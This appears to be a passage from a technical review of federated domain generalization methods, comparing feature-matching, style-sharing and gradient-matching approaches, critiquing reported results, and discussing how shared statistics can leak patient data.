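The number of clients alone cannot explain a gap of 30 to 40 points, because FedSR was still slightly ahead of FedAvg on PACS at 30 clients. FedSR can also fail with very few clients. In *FedDAG*, Che, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran it on retinal images from six sources, holding out each source in turn for testing. Its average AUC (a score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones, where 50 is chance) was 61.3, against 70.2 for FedAvg.

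The backbone is also an unlikely cause. Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on PACS, while the benchmark used the larger ResNet-50, which should help. The test domain isn't the cause either, since photographs are the easiest of the four domains for FedSR, with 93.8% accuracy in its own paper.

Short training is a more plausible explanation for FedSR's low score. Every client took 5,000 steps in the original PACS experiments, but a PACS client with 50 images takes about 100 in the benchmark's preprint. FedSR puts a new layer on top of the pretrained network and adds noise to its output, so it needs more training before it can classify images, and a score near 60% with seven classes suggests that training was incomplete. Tuning may have made this worse. The norm penalty sums over features, so a weight that suits the 512 features of the ResNet-18 version penalises 2,048 features of the same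 size four times as heavily. Nguyen and colleagues chose their weights by random search for each dataset. Running FedSR in the benchmark for longer, first with both weights at zero and then with the penalties switched on, could separate these explanations.

### Sending class averages

Liao and colleagues' own method, FedDIM, does send something extra. A classifier's score for class $k$ is the sum $\sum_j W_{jk} z_j$, where $z_j$ is feature $j$ and $W_{jk}$ its weight. FedDIM keeps the separate products $W_{jk}z_j$ in what Liao and colleagues call an insight matrix, which records how much each feature contributed to each class. Every client uploads its model and its average matrix for each class. The server averages these over clients, smooths the result over rounds, and sends it back. Each client then adds the penalty

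$$\beta\,\big\| I(x) - \bar I_y \big\|^2,$$

where $I(x)$ is the matrix for one example and $\bar I_y$ the shared average for its label.

This is feature matching with weights. If the shared average came from the client's current classifier and mean features $\bar z_y$, the penalty would be

$$\beta \sum_j \Big(\sum_k W_{jk}^2\Big)\,(z_j - \bar z_{y,j})^2,$$

so a feature counts in proportion to how strongly the classifier uses it. Differences in a feature that the classifier ignores cost nothing, which is sensible, because a trace of the scanner does no harm if no prediction depends on it.

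The same algebra shows that clients upload more than they need to. With 2,048 features and OfficeHome's 65 classes, the matrices have about 8.7 million entries, about a third of the number of parameters in a ResNet-50. Each average matrix is the classifier's weights times the client's mean features for that class. The server already receives the weights, so clients could replace the matrices with 65 mean vectors, or 133,120 numbers.

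FedDIM averaged 82.7% accuracy over four datasets (the three in the table and VLCS) with one client per domain, against 80.6% for FedAvg. With 30 to 50 clients it averaged 80.4% against 77.3%, so its lead grew from 2.1 to 3.1 points. Liao and colleagues tuned FedDIM by grid search but gave the baselines the settings from their original papers, which favours FedDIM against FedSR and FedADG. The ablation with 30 to 50 clients is more informative: matching the final class scores reached 78.4%, matching plain features 79.5%, and matching the weighted products 80.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from pulling each example towards a class average that all clients share.

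*Federated Semi-supervised Medical Image Classification via Inter-client Relation Matching* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedIRM, which also exchanges class summaries. Here IRM stands for inter-client relation matching and is unrelated to invariant risk minimisation. Clients with labelled images summarise how the model's predictions for each disease spread over the others, and clients without labels train to reproduce those relations. The similarly named Fed-IRM of Back de Luca and colleagues, with a hyphen, does use the IRMv1 penalty. When a recent table lists FedIRM as a baseline, readers may need to check the citation to tell whether the result is evidence about invariant risk minimisation.

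### Borrowing styles

Clients can also exchange the look of their images. In Gupta, Sutar and colleagues' *FedAlign*, each client computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel (such as red, green and blue) for a tenth of its images, and uploads these with its model. The server pools them and sends the pool to all clients. A client then restyles its own image $x$ with a pair $(\mu',\sigma')$ from the pool:

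$$\hat x = \sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{mix}} = a\,\mu(x) + (1-a)\,\mu',$$

with $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ mixed in the same way and $a$ drawn at random. If a dark scan has a mean of 0.2 and a deviation of 0.1, and the borrowed values are 0.6 and 0.2, an equal mix turns a pixel of 0.3 into 0.55. FedAlign also applies a chain of ordinary image distortions.

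The added losses compare the original image with two such copies. One pulls together the features of images with the same label, another keeps the features of an image and its copies close, and a third does the same for the predictions. A discriminator is also trained to distinguish originals from copies, while the featuriser is trained to prevent this. No loss compares two clients' features. The losses depend on other clients' data only through the borrowed styles, so a hospital with a single scanner can compute all of them.

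All methods in the comparison used a MobileNetV3 network and ten communication rounds. CCST and FedCCRL are other methods that share information across clients. CCST restyles images as well, but with the help of a second pretrained network. Average accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedSR | CCST | FedCCRL | FedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.9 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
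| OfficeHome | 66.0 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Caltech-10 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| miniDomainNet | 59.9 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

FedAlign beats FedAvg by six points on PACS, the largest lead in the table. PACS is the dataset whose domains are styles, and CCST improves on FedAvg by more than half as much there but by almost nothing on OfficeHome. This agrees with the experiments of Back de Luca and colleagues, in which augmentation helped more than any change of objective. FedADG scored 4.7 points below FedAvg on PACS.

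The preprint raises doubts about some of these figures. In it, Gupta, Sutar and colleagues (2025) describe a version of FedAlign without the chain of image distortions. Yet FedAlign's scores on every domain of PACS, Caltech-10 and miniDomainNet are identical to the second decimal in both versions, and its four OfficeHome scores are each exactly 1.00 point higher in the later one. Retraining a changed method is very unlikely to produce that pattern. With the preprint's scores, FedAlign would average 68.1% on OfficeHome and fall just behind FedCCRL, which the preprint's table does not include. The preprint also puts FedAvg ahead of FedAlign on Caltech-10, at 94.0%, but FedAvg's row probably contains a copying error, because three of its four domain scores are the same as FedADG's.

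### Brain scans from 34 sites

Results on artificial splits of PACS are weak evidence about data from real scanners. *FedDAPL* (Safari Loaliyan, Ambite and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on naturally divided data, because it measures the gain from feature matching both with pooled data and with separate clients. The task is to predict a person's age from a brain scan. The training set has 1,587 scans from 15 sites, divided among five clients with three sites each, and one client holds about 60% of the scans. The test set has 594 scans from 19 other sites.

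They match features with a domain-adversarial network (DANN), in which a discriminator is trained to predict the site from the features and the featuriser is trained to make that prediction fail. DANN has the same aim as MMD and CORAL. In the group's earlier pooled comparison on this dataset, it did better on unseen sites than IRM and CORAL.

In the naive federated version, each client trains its own discriminator and the server averages them with the rest of the model. A local discriminator needs to separate only the client's own sites, and during a long local run it loses whatever the average contained about the others. FedDAPL therefore adds the penalty

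$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\big\|\theta_{D,k} - \theta_D\big\|^2,$$

which keeps the discriminator's parameters on client $k$ close to the server's version $\theta_D$. The anchored discriminator retains some knowledge of sites that the client has never seen, so it can penalise features that set this client apart from the rest. Nothing leaves the client except network parameters. The mean errors in years, over ten runs, were:

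| Data | No matching | Naive DANN | Anchored DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 5.70 | 5.12 | – |
| Five clients | 6.25 | 7.28 | 5.62 |

With pooled data, matching reduces the error by 0.58 years. The naive federated version, which simply copies the method to the clients, increases the error by 1.03 years. The anchored version keeps the discriminators close to one another and restores the full advantage, reducing the error by 0.63 years.

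Safari Loaliyan and colleagues state that FedDAPL reduces FedAvg's error by 22%, but their table gives 10%. They also chose $\mu$ on the same 594 scans on which they report results. This probably matters little, because the error stayed below 5.9 years both at half the chosen value and at more than twice it. On the dataset's official split, FedDAPL improved on FedAvg by less, reducing the error from 4.14 to 3.88 years. Anchoring every parameter, as FedProx does, gave errors of about nine years, so general protection against client drift does not explain the result.

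Che and colleagues developed FedDAG for medical data. It trains a generator $\mathcal G$ on each client that alters an image, $\hat x = x + \alpha\,\mathcal G(x)$, so that its features change as much as possible (up to a limit) while its diagnosis stays recognisable. The task model then learns to give the original and altered images the same features. Clients upload both the task model and the generator, and test one another's models on their own validation images. Models that do well on other clients' images get more weight in the average. The table gives the average AUC on sites absent from training.

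| Images | FedAvg | FedProx | FedSR | FedDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 90.8 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| MIDOG2022 (dividing cells) | 76.5 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| GDRBench (retinas) | 70.2 | 73.1 | 61.3 | 78.3 |

FedDAG leads FedAvg by four to eight points here, and by 5.8 on a fourth dataset, of skin lesions. On Camelyon17, FedProx achieves half of that lead, although it has no means of finding features that carry over to new hospitals. In the ablation on that dataset, invented styles alone scored 93.5 and the new averaging alone 93.4, so they contribute about equally. FedSR's results are mixed even within a single dataset. On Camelyon17, its AUC is three points above FedAvg's but its accuracy is three points below, so it ranks slides better but misclassifies more of them.

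### What shared statistics can reveal

Averages look harmless because they describe groups, but on a small client the group may be one patient. If a hospital has a single case of some disease, FedDIM's average matrix for that class, divided by the classifier's weights, is that patient's feature vector. Two patients are not much safer under CORAL. If their feature vectors are $a$ and $b$, the covariance matrix is $\frac12(a-b)(a-b)^\top$, which gives the difference $a-b$ up to its sign, and together with the mean this yields both vectors. Groups this small do occur, as on the benchmark's PACS clients. Averages also leak through change. If a class grows from $n$ patients to $n+1$ while the model stays the same, the newcomer's features are

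$$(n+1)\,\bar z_{\text{new}} - n\,\bar z_{\text{old}}.$$

The server has the network that produced the features, so it can search for an image that produces the same ones. Model inversion uses a similar search. The best-known version, DeepInversion, starts from noise and adjusts it until the averages and variances inside the network match those its batch normalisation layers recorded in training.

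Gupta and colleagues defend FedAlign by arguing that an image cannot be restored from a mean and a standard deviation. They are right about reconstruction, since a colour image has 150,528 pixel values and these statistics amount to only six numbers. But six precise numbers can still identify an image. Anyone who already has a patient's scan can compute its six numbers and look for a match in the pool, which every client receives. A match reveals that the patient was treated at a participating hospital. Che and colleagues add that regulations may forbid sharing such attributes even where reconstruction is hard.

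Secure aggregation would help some methods by hiding the individual messages, so that the server learns only the sum of what the clients send. The cross-client CORAL gradient could be computed this way because it needs only the average covariance. FedAlign passes on the statistics of single images, so it could not use secure aggregation.

Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) respond by using inversion constructively in *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*.

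1. Each client trains a model alone and sends the server only the last part, a batch normalisation layer and one linear layer.
2. The server starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the linear layer assigns them a chosen label and their mean and variance match the values in the normalisation layer. This produces 200 artificial feature vectors per client.
3. On these, the server trains a translator $T$ that converts features from one client's distribution to another's while preserving the class, and sends it to all clients.
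4. In ordinary federated rounds, each client adds the penalty $\|\Phi(x) - T(\Phi(x))\|^2$, which is small if translation to another client changes little.

The server can thus compare clients without receiving any real features. Palakkadavath and colleagues argue that statistics from one layer are not enough to reconstruct images, whereas those from all layers may be. But from step 4 onwards the clients upload their complete networks in every round, and a ResNet-50 has normalisation layers throughout. Unless clients withhold the statistics stored in those layers, the server receives the information that the first step was designed to protect. Plain FedAvg has the same weakness, so the method adds little risk but does not remove the existing one. Palakkadavath and colleagues did not try to attack their own system.

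The accuracy gain from matching is also modest. The full method scores 88.2% on PACS, compared with 82.3% for FedAvg in the same table, but the paper's own setup reaches 86.8% without the penalty or the new averaging rule. The penalty alone adds 1.05 points on PACS and 0.16 on OfficeHome. It helps more on the hardest domains, adding 2.1 points on PACS sketches and 0.9 on OfficeHome clip art.

### Pretrained models

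With large pretrained models, these methods have as little room to improve accuracy as the pooled penalties do. *FedSDAF*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), uses adapters, small trainable layers inside a pretrained vision transformer. In a preliminary experiment, they trained an adapter on each PACS domain in turn, without aligning features across domains, and tested it on each of the others. The twelve accuracies ranged from 94.2% to 98.9% and averaged 97.3%.

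In nine of the twelve cases, an adapter trained on another domain beat one trained on the test domain. For example, an adapter trained on paintings scored 97.1% on sketches, while one trained on sketches scored 94.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that training on a foreign style forces a model to learn what is essential about each class. A simpler explanation is that the pretrained network already separates the seven classes in every style, so the adapter's training images hardly matter.

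FedSDAF itself gives each client two adapters. One stays private, the other goes to the server for averaging, and a loss makes their predictions agree:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{shared}}\|p_{\text{private}}] + \text{KL}[p_{\text{private}}\|p_{\text{shared}}]\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and the two distributions are the predictions with each adapter. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, in a comparison that includes prompt tuning (PromptFL) and adapter tuning (FedCLIP). These results are not evidence for aligning features across clients, because the loss compares only two adapters on the same client. If anything, FedSDAF relies on the opposite idea, that domain-specific knowledge is worth keeping.

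Aligning features across clients can help only if training changes those features. In a vision-language model such as CLIP, prompt tuning often changes only the text that describes each class. The image features stay fixed, so an MMD or CORAL penalty on them has zero gradient and cannot affect training. The same is true of a linear classifier trained on frozen features. IRMv1 would still have an effect in both cases, because it depends on the predictions. Adapters change the image features, so a cross-client penalty could affect how they are trained. Testing whether the penalty helps would require training the same adapters with and without it, on images that the pretrained model has not already learned well.

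## Methods that match gradients across clients

To compare features, clients have to send statistics, class averages or styles as well as their models. Comparing gradients takes less extra communication because clients in FedAvg already send something close to them. If a client takes one local step of size $\eta$, the model it returns differs from the model it received by $-\eta$ times its gradient. After several steps, the difference is proportional to the sum of the gradients along the client's path, which still shows the direction in which the client's data moved the model.

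The clients' gradients carry information about false cues. At the pooled ERM solution these gradients add up to zero, so with two clients of equal size they are exactly opposite. For example, a training step on one hospital's data might increase the weight on a trace of the scanner, while a step on the other's would decrease it. Under IRM's condition, changing the classifier would not reduce either hospital's loss, so both classifier gradients are zero. Gradient matching is meant to move training from opposing gradients to this condition.

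### From disagreement to a penalty

Guo and colleagues derive their method, FedIIR, from the clients' best classifiers. Let $w_c^*$ be the best classifier for client $c$ on top of the features $\Phi$. The prediction disagreement is the largest gap between two such classifiers on any feature value $z$:

$$I(\Phi) = \sup_z\, \sup_{c,c'} \big|w_c^*(z) - w_{c'}^*(z)\big|.$$

If the same scan features mean a 30% chance of disease at one hospital and a 50% chance at another, the disagreement is at least 0.2. IRM's condition holds if the disagreement is zero.

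A client would have to train to the end to find its best classifier. Guo and colleagues approximate it by a single gradient step from the shared classifier, whose parameters are $\omega$. To first order, the predictions of two clients then differ by at most

$$\|\nabla_\omega w(z;\omega)\| \cdot \|\nabla_\omega R_c - \nabla_\omega R_{c'}\|.$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the prediction is to the classifier's parameters. FedIIR drops it and penalises the second, which contains only gradients. It also replaces the gap between two clients by the gap to the average, so that each client can compute its own term:

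$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[R_c(f) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\omega R_c(f) - \nabla_\omega R(f)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the average risk and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight. The squared gap, averaged over clients, is the variance of the classifier gradient. IRMv1 instead penalises the squared size of the gradient with respect to a classifier that is a single number. The average squared size of a gradient equals its variance when the average gradient is zero.

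Dropping the first factor makes it possible to shrink FedIIR's penalty just by rescaling the model, which IRMv1 prevents by fixing its classifier. With a linear classifier, halving all features and doubling the classifier's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts FedIIR's penalty to a quarter of its value.

Gradients can also be equal without being zero. In the earlier example with the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$, a model that uses only $X_2$, with a weight of 1, has a gradient of 2 on both clients. Its penalty is zero, although a slightly smaller weight would lower the risk on both clients. A model that uses only $X_1$ can also reach a zero penalty, but its average risk is 15 instead of 1. With the scale of the features held fixed, a large $\gamma$ therefore selects the effect over the cause, as V-REx does. Guo and colleagues' argument that equal gradients lead to an invariant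 model assumes that the average gradient also reaches zero, which a heavy penalty can prevent.

### One round of FedIIR

1. The server sends the model to a random subset of clients.
2. Each of these clients computes the gradient of its classifier over all its data and sends it. The server returns the average, $g_\omega$.
3. Each client trains locally on $R_c + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_\omega R_c - g_\omega\|^2$. It uses small batches for both terms and holds $g_\omega$ fixed.
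4. The server averages the clients' updates.

Step 2 adds a small extra exchange, since a linear classifier with 512 features and seven classes has only 3,591 parameters. The client also needs another pass over its data, and step 3 involves second derivatives. In *HFedATM*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) timed FedIIR and FedAvg on four datasets and found that a FedIIR round took 3 to 8% longer.

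When only a few clients take part, the average of their gradients is a noisy estimate of the average over all clients. FedIIR smooths it with a moving average that gives each new round a weight of 5%. But step 3 still squares a small-batch estimate of the client's own gradient, which inflates the penalty as it does in IRMv1.

### Which new clients the guarantee covers

Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the risk for new clients whose data distribution is a weighted combination of the $K$ training clients' distributions. The weights add up to 1, and each is at least $-\nu$. With $\nu = 0$ the new client is an ordinary mixture of the old ones, and with $\nu > 0$ it may lie outside their range. If the loss never exceeds $M$, then

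$$R_{\text{new}} \le R + (1+K\nu)\,M\,\big(I(\Phi) + \rho\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the largest total variation distance between two clients' input distributions.

Colored MNIST shows how loose this bound is. Its test environment has 90% of colours reversed, compared with 20% and 10% in the two training environments. Since $0.9 = 8\times0.2 - 7\times0.1$, $\nu$ is 7 and the factor $1+K\nu$ is 15. The combinations of digit and colour differ between the training environments by $\rho = 0.05$. For a perfect invariant model, the bound on the error rate is therefore $0.25 + 15\times0.05 = 1$, while the true error rate is 0.25.

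The bound is even less informative on natural images. Cartoons and sketches hardly overlap in pixel space, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound exceeds the maximum loss even for ordinary mixtures. FedIIR cannot reduce $\rho$ because it depends on the raw images. Images from a new scanner are also generally not a combination of images from old scanners.

The convergence theorem in the same paper doesn't show an advantage over plain training either. It assumes fixed features and guarantees that FedIIR approaches a stationary point of the plain average risk, up to an error that grows with $\gamma$. For a convex loss, that point is the pooled ERM solution, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

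### Results with few and many clients

Guo and colleagues tested FedIIR on four image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. In the first setting each training domain was one client and all clients took part in every round. In the second, they divided the same domains among 50 clients, and only as many clients as there were training domains (three or five) took part in a round. Accuracies in per cent were:

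| Clients | Method | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | FedAvg | 94.5 | 76.3 | 83.1 | 68.5 | 80.6 |
| 3 or 5 | FedIIR | 95.0 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 69.2 | 81.1 |
| 50 | FedAvg | 90.8 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| 50 | FedSR | 91.2 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 69.8 |
| 50 | FedIIR | 93.0 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 77.0 |

FedIIR gains half a point with one client per domain, about as much as CORAL gains in the better pooled comparisons. With 50 clients, it gains 5.7 points. Both settings use the same domains and test images, so the larger gain is unlikely to come from removing more false cues.

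The amount of training did change with the number of clients. Every participating client made one pass through its data per round, for 100 rounds. That amounts to 100 passes through the whole training set with three clients, but only six when three out of 50 clients take part in each round. FedAvg had probably not finished learning after six passes, and the training curves show FedIIR ahead mainly in the first 50 rounds.

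It is odd that a penalty speeds up training, because a larger $\gamma$ slows it down, according to Guo and colleagues' analysis. The moving average may be the reason. When each round samples three of the 50 clients at random, at least one of the three training domains is missing in about three rounds out of four, but the moving average still holds gradients from the missing domain. Step sizes could also be responsible, since a larger step size would help by itself in such a short run. Guo and colleagues tuned with few clients, kept the settings for 50, and list the step sizes for FedIIR but not for FedAvg.

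The FedIIR paper also varied $\gamma$ with 50 clients on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome. FedIIR beat FedAvg at $\gamma = 0.0001$, 0.001 and 0.01, but did worse at 0.1. The paper attributes this to the smaller step size that a larger $\gamma$ requires. But the step-size limit in its theorem is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, which is only 0.5% lower at $\gamma = 0.1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the theorem doesn't explain the worse result. Anyone who uses FedIIR can expect to have to tune $\gamma$ carefully.

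### Why FedAvg scores 69% in one paper and 95% in another

On PACS with 50 single-domain clients, FedAvg reached 68.8%. In the benchmark of Bai and colleagues it reached 95.4% with 100 single-domain clients. The test domain explains most of the difference. The benchmark tests only on photographs, while 68.8% is an average over four test domains:

| Test domain | FedAvg, 3 clients | FedAvg, 50 clients | FedIIR, 3 clients | FedIIR, 50 clients |
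|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 82.6 | 69.9 | 82.9 | 78.4 |
| Cartoons | 77.0 | 59.0 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| Photographs | 94.3 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 88.8 |
| Sketches | 78.5 | 55.4 | 81.9 | 66.6 |

On photographs, FedAvg loses only 3.4 points between 3 and 50 clients, and the gap between the two papers shrinks from 27 points to less than five. The networks in both papers were pretrained on photographs, so this domain needs the least further learning. It is also the only domain where FedIIR does worse than FedAvg with 50 clients, so testing only on photographs would have missed FedIIR's gains of 8 to 11 points on the other three.

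Differences in training can account for the rest. Bai and colleagues give no sampling rate and describe every client as training in every round. Their conference version lists 80 rounds for PACS. At one pass per round, that would be 80 passes through the data, compared with six for Guo and colleagues. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the Adam optimiser, which usually makes faster progress in few steps than plain gradient descent. The FedIIR experiments used plain gradient descent and a ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues also tuned on a held-out domain, whereas Guo and colleagues tuned on data from the training domains with three clients. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

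FedIIR's large gain therefore came in short training runs where few clients took part at once, a setting that is common when the clients are phones. Ten hospitals that all train in every round are closer to the setting where the gain was half a point.

### Fish and Fishr

Fish, which the benchmark includes, directly rewards agreement between the gradients of different domains. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-Free On-Server Matching Gradient* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes Fish's objective as the average loss minus a multiple of the inner products $\langle g_u, g_v\rangle$ between these gradients. An inner product is positive if a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one domain also lowers it on the other.

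Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, so Fish uses a shortcut. It takes steps on one domain after another with a copy of the model, then moves the real model part of the way towards the copy. A step on domain A followed by a step on domain B moves the copy by

$$-\eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A,$$

to second order, where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives on B. Averaged over both orders of the domains, the last term is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla\langle g_A, g_B\rangle$, which increases the inner product. FedAvg's clients all start from the same model and train in parallel, so their average has no such term linking one client to another. To obtain it, the model would have to travel from client to client.

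The benchmark ran Fish inside each client, where it can match only the client's own domains. On PACS it scored 93.6% with pooled data, 65.3% at λ = 1 and 34.5% at λ = 0.1. Slow training is a likely cause of the drop, because the real model moved only a tenth of the way towards the copy each time. Pooled training has enough steps to make up for that, but training on the benchmark's small clients does not. Oversampling the few images from a client's second domain may add to the drop at λ = 0.1.

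The text results fit this explanation. On Py150, where the benchmark's settings list a full move instead of a tenth, Fish stayed within 0.2 points of ERM at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0 but was 3.3 points behind at λ = 1. On CivilComments, Fish had the best pooled score of all methods, 67.1%, but fell to 42.4% at λ = 1 and 34.0% at λ = 0.1. The last two scores varied by 16 to 17 points between runs.

Fishr matches the variance of per-example gradients across domains, instead of the mean gradient. Its penalty is the squared distance between a domain's variances and their average over all domains, so clients could compute it from shared averages, much like a cross-client CORAL penalty. But there may be little to gain. In the pooled comparison of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, Fish scored higher than ERM by 0.2 points on VLCS, 0.2 on PACS and 1.8 on OfficeHome. Fishr scored 0.6 points higher than ERM on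 VLCS but lower on PACS and OfficeHome.

### Masking and reweighting on the server

The server can also check whether the clients' updates agree, with no change to the clients themselves. FedGMA compares the updates parameter by parameter, favouring components that agree with the dominant direction across clients and shrinking those that conflict with it.

With many small clients, such a rule can treat noise as conflict. Suppose a useful change to one parameter has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 across 100 clients. About 62 clients' updates would then raise the parameter and 38 would lower it, which looks like disagreement. But the average is three standard errors above zero, and plain averaging would keep it.

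The rule can also keep a false cue. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so early in training both clients' gradients increase the weight on colour. The gradients oppose each other only later, when the model's reliance on colour is between the levels that the two clients' data support.

In the 100-client benchmark, FedGMA scored between 72% and 75% on PACS, about 20 points below FedAvg. It trailed FedAvg by about four to six points on Py150, and on CivilComments it reached about 20% on the worst group, against 33 to 36% for FedAvg. It beat FedAvg by up to 1.2 points on FEMNIST and by 1.4 to 9.8 points on CelebA. Masking removes part of every update, so some of the deficit may again come from slow training over a fixed number of rounds.

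Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues propose FedOMG, which looks for a new direction close to FedAvg's. Let $\bar g$ be FedAvg's average update. The server finds the weights, non-negative and adding up to 1, for which the combination $v = \sum_u a_u g_u$ of the clients' updates minimises

$$v\cdot\bar g + \kappa\,\|\bar g\|\,\|v\|,$$

and then uses the update $\bar g + \kappa\|\bar g\|\,v/\|v\|$. Among all updates within a distance $\kappa\|\bar g\|$ of FedAvg's, this one has the largest inner product with the client it suits least.

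For example, suppose two clients send the updates $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. FedAvg's average is $(1, 0.5)$, whose inner product with the second client's update is −0.5, so it would hurt that client. With $\kappa = 0.5$, FedOMG puts all the weight on the second client and changes the update to about $(0.6, 0.9)$. Its inner products with the two clients' updates are 1.8 and 0.3, so both clients benefit.

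The following accuracies are for a ResNet-18 with one client per training domain:

| Dataset | ERM, pooled | FedAvg | FedIIR | FedOMG | FedIIR with FedOMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.7 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 66.5 |

FedOMG beats FedAvg by six to nine points and pooled ERM by two to four, even though it can only reweight three updates per round. With $\kappa = 0.5$ the correction is at most half as long as FedAvg's update, so FedOMG can converge only where FedAvg would. In a regression with a single optimum, such as the one on $X_1$ and $X_2$, small steps would therefore lead it to the ERM solution, which relies on the false cue. A neural network has many solutions with low training loss, and FedOMG may reach a better one along its path, but its update rule doesn't ensure that this solution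 is invariant.

Better balance between domains could explain part of the gain. When photographs are the test domain, sketches make up nearly half of the training images, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found that FedAvg's update pointed much more towards sketches than towards the other domains. FedAvg with equal weights for all domains would be a useful control. The comparison with FedIIR is also not matched, because its scores on PACS and VLCS are identical to those of Guo and colleagues, who trained for one local pass per round instead of five.

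With 100 clients, protecting the least-suited one is riskier, since that client may just have the noisiest update. In one test by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues on the benchmark's CelebA data, FedOMG learned more slowly than the other methods at first but kept improving after they levelled off.

### A test by another group, on images and text

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues compared FedSR and FedIIR with FedAvg on 100 clients, using the benchmark's partition at λ = 1, 0.1 and 0. The clients are split evenly among ten stations. Each station averages its clients' models, and the server combines the stations' models. All clients take part in every round, so plain averaging at both levels is close to ordinary FedAvg.

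Their results favour both methods at every λ. The text task is to classify Amazon reviews from a product category absent from training. On book reviews at λ = 1, FedIIR scored 72.6% and FedAvg 70.3%. On DVD reviews, FedIIR led by 2.7 points at λ = 0.1 and 2.6 at λ = 0, where FedSR led by 2.2. For one unseen camera location in TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs, the scores at λ = 0 were 27.1% for FedAvg, 28.9% for FedSR and 29.6% for FedIIR. With larger networks, the average accuracies were:

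| Network and dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | FedSR | FedIIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PACS | 87.4 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-18, OfficeHome | 75.9 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-18, TerraInc | 49.8 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 53.1 |
| DeBERTa, Amazon reviews | 75.1 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 77.9 |

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper describes FedSR as a method that generates surrogate data and FedIIR as one that acts when the server aggregates. Neither description matches the published method, so it is unclear what the paper tested. Its main image experiments used LeNet-5, a small 1998 network for reading digits, yet it reports 84.1% for FedIIR on unseen cartoons, which is higher than the 75.8% Guo and colleagues reached on cartoons with a pretrained ResNet-18 and only three clients. The gaps between methods are also unusually regular, with FedProx exactly 0.4 points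 ahead of FedAvg in all four rows.

The paper's own method, HFedATM, changes how the server merges the stations' models. It first reorders convolutional filters so that similar ones line up. For each linear layer it then computes

$$W = \Big(\sum_e G_e\Big)^{-1}\sum_e G_e W_e,$$

where $W_e$ are station $e$'s weights and $G_e$ is the average of its clients' matrices $X^\top X$ of the layer's inputs. Apart from centring and scale, these are the covariance matrices that a cross-client CORAL penalty would use, but here they serve to merge models and not to align features. On DVD reviews at λ = 0, the new merging rule raised FedAvg from 64.0% to 75.6%, more than four times FedIIR's gain.

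The ablation is another reason to doubt that result. Without filter reordering, HFedATM's average on the reviews fell from 78.5% to 72.2%. But the text model in the main experiments is RoBERTa, which has no convolutional filters to reorder, so removing that step should have changed nothing. Until another group repeats these experiments, they are weak evidence that FedIIR improves results on text.
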